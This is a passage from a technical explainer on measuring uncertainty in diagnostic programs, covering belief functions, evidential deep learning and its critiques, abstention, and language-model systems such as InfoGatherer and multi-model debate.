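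Suppose two past patients similar to the new one had d1, with masses of 0.6 and 0.5, and a less similar patient had d2, with a mass of 0.3. The first two combine to give d1 a mass of 0.8. Adding the third gives 0.737 to d1 and 0.079 to d2, and leaves 0.184 uncommitted. If the new patient resembled none of the past ones, all three masses would be close to zero and almost all belief would stay uncommitted. The program could then refer the patient to a specialist. A program that only counts the diagnoses among the three nearest patients would give d1 two thirds of the vote, however little those patients resembled the new one.

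*Evidential deep learning* applies a similar idea to neural networks. In its standard form, the network reads a patient's data and gives each diagnosis an amount of evidence, which is zero or more. To turn this into masses, the program adds the number of diagnoses, n, to the total evidence and divides by the sum:

mass on a diagnosis = its evidence / (n + total evidence)

uncommitted mass = n / (n + total evidence).

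For evidence of 12, 4 and 1 on three diagnoses, the masses are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, and 0.15 stays uncommitted. Dividing the 0.15 equally gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. One network therefore supplies both a diagnosis and a measure of the lack of evidence. The usual probabilistic alternative is an ensemble, in which the builder trains several networks and measures how much their predictions differ. An ensemble takes several times as much computation.

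The measure of ignorance has a serious fault, however. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that many of the training methods for these networks, despite their different justifications, aim at the same kind of target. For a common group of them, the ideal output for a patient x is

evidence for diagnosis d = ν × P(d | x),

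where ν is a constant that the builder chooses before training. The probabilities sum to 1, so the total evidence is always ν. With three diagnoses and ν set to 17, the uncommitted mass is 3/20, or 0.15, for every patient, whether the network has learned from a hundred cases or a million.

Real ignorance should shrink as cases accumulate. If a program counted similar patients and used the same formula, 17 patients would leave 0.15 uncommitted and 1,700 would leave about 0.002. A perfectly trained evidential network would still output 0.15, because that number depends on the builder's setting rather than on the amount of data.

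Removing the constant does not solve the problem. As ν increases without limit, the uncommitted mass falls to zero, and the network's output represents complete knowledge of the probabilities. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses the method to study clicks on search results, accepts a similar criticism and cites a proof that the ideal output of such training concentrates on a single point. It defends the method as a useful rule of thumb because rewarding the network for spreading its belief and stopping the training early can prevent this in practice.

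Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the resulting measures are relative rather than absolute. A higher uncommitted mass may indicate more epistemic uncertainty about one patient than about another, but a mass of 0.15 does not measure the amount of that uncertainty.

Evidential networks can still be useful for recognising inputs unlike their training data, such as a patient whose disease is missing from the list. According to Shen and colleagues, the networks do this well even though they measure uncertainty poorly. Shen and colleagues improve the measurement by training several networks on different samples of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the disagreement among them. This requires more computation during training, which removes part of the method's main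 advantage.

Probabilistic alternatives are also an imperfect standard. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) tested whether uncertainty fell with more data, as it should, in evidential networks, ensembles and a method that randomly switches off parts of a network. It proposes a modified ensemble to restore this property, which suggests that ordinary ensembles can lack it too. Beating an ordinary ensemble therefore does not establish that an evidential network's uncommitted mass is accurate.

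### When to refuse a diagnosis

A Bayesian program can refuse doubtful cases without a separate measure of ignorance, though builders often want one for this purpose. If all errors are equally harmful and the aim is to make as few as possible among the cases it accepts, the program should refuse those where its chosen diagnosis is least probable. This rule is the same whether the doubt comes from missing knowledge or from diseases that look alike, but the source of the doubt does matter for other decisions, such as whether to collect more records or look for a new test.

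In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) examined whether one measure could serve all these purposes. They tested fourteen methods on data sets, mostly of images, in which several people had labelled each item. They used the spread of the labels to estimate the true probabilities, which let them separate avoidable error from disagreement that no program could remove. The ranking of the methods changed with the task, and some of the best methods for one purpose were among the worst for another. The researchers conclude that studies should state which decision an uncertainty measure is meant to support. For a diagnostic program, good results at spotting unfamiliar images are weak evidence that it will withhold a diagnosis from the right patients.

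### Belief functions and language models

A language model can supply masses by reading medical text, so an expert doesn't have to answer thousands of questions. *InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a program for medical and legal questions that retrieves passages from textbooks and prompts a language model to identify which answers each passage supports. The model can put mass on a single value of a variable, on a pair or on the full list, so a passage with wording such as "may indicate" can leave much of the mass uncommitted. The program combines passages by Yager's rule, which turns conflict into uncommitted mass. It then asks the user questions until one answer reaches a pignistic probability of 0.85, and abstains if none has after 15 turns.

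The researchers compared this with a Bayesian version that asked the language model for probabilities and used equal probabilities when the text did not supply them. They tested both versions with two fairly small language models, and another language model played the patient or client. The table gives the share of cases in which the program found the right answer.

| Language model and subject | Cases | Bayesian version | Belief functions |
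|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano, medicine | 1,273 | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, medicine | 1,273 | 64.2% | 68.1% |
| gpt-5-nano, law | 211 | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, law | 211 | 57.9% | 64.3% |

Belief functions did better in all four comparisons, and they needed slightly fewer questions, but the evidence is modest. The medical difference for gpt-5-nano is about 23 cases, and the legal differences are about 11 and 14. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, chance could easily explain every difference except the medical one for Qwen3. The medical questions came from examinations, and not all of them asked for a diagnosis; one, for example, asked for the normal pressures in a chamber of the heart.

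The Bayesian version is a closer competitor than most because it used the same documents and also chose questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty. It would have been stronger if it had asked the language model for a best estimate when a passage gave no probability, instead of treating all possibilities as equally likely. The two versions also differed in the numbers they requested, how they combined them and how they measured uncertainty when choosing a question, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the combination rule.

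The source of the text affected medical scores more than the choice between masses and probabilities did. The belief-function program's medical score rose from 69.3 to 74.6 per cent when gpt-5-nano wrote its own reference document instead of using the textbooks. The program's legal score fell from 66.5 to 64.1 per cent, a smaller change than its 5.2-point lead over the Bayesian version.

*InfoGatherer* does not show that the program abstains on the right cases. Its main score is the share of all conversations that end in the right answer, so abstaining on a case that the program would have got wrong does not raise the score. A test of abstention would report how often the program abstained and how accurate it was on the remaining cases, and would have the Bayesian version abstain on the same number of cases.

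Other researchers use Dempster's rule to combine the outputs of several language models. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) applies it to models that debate a question, and mentions earlier uses in detecting false statements and reconciling conflicting documents. The rule assumes that the outputs are independent, but a debate can easily make them dependent. If two of three models have merely copied the third's output, the rule counts the same evidence three times, as it would if a physician entered one test under three names.

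*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that models answering medical questions agreed more often after consulting one another, but their agreement became a poorer guide to which questions they should leave to someone else. Simple Bayes would also overstate the evidence if it counted their answers as independent findings. A builder can reduce this risk under either method by collecting each model's opinion before the discussion starts, though models trained on similar text may still share errors.
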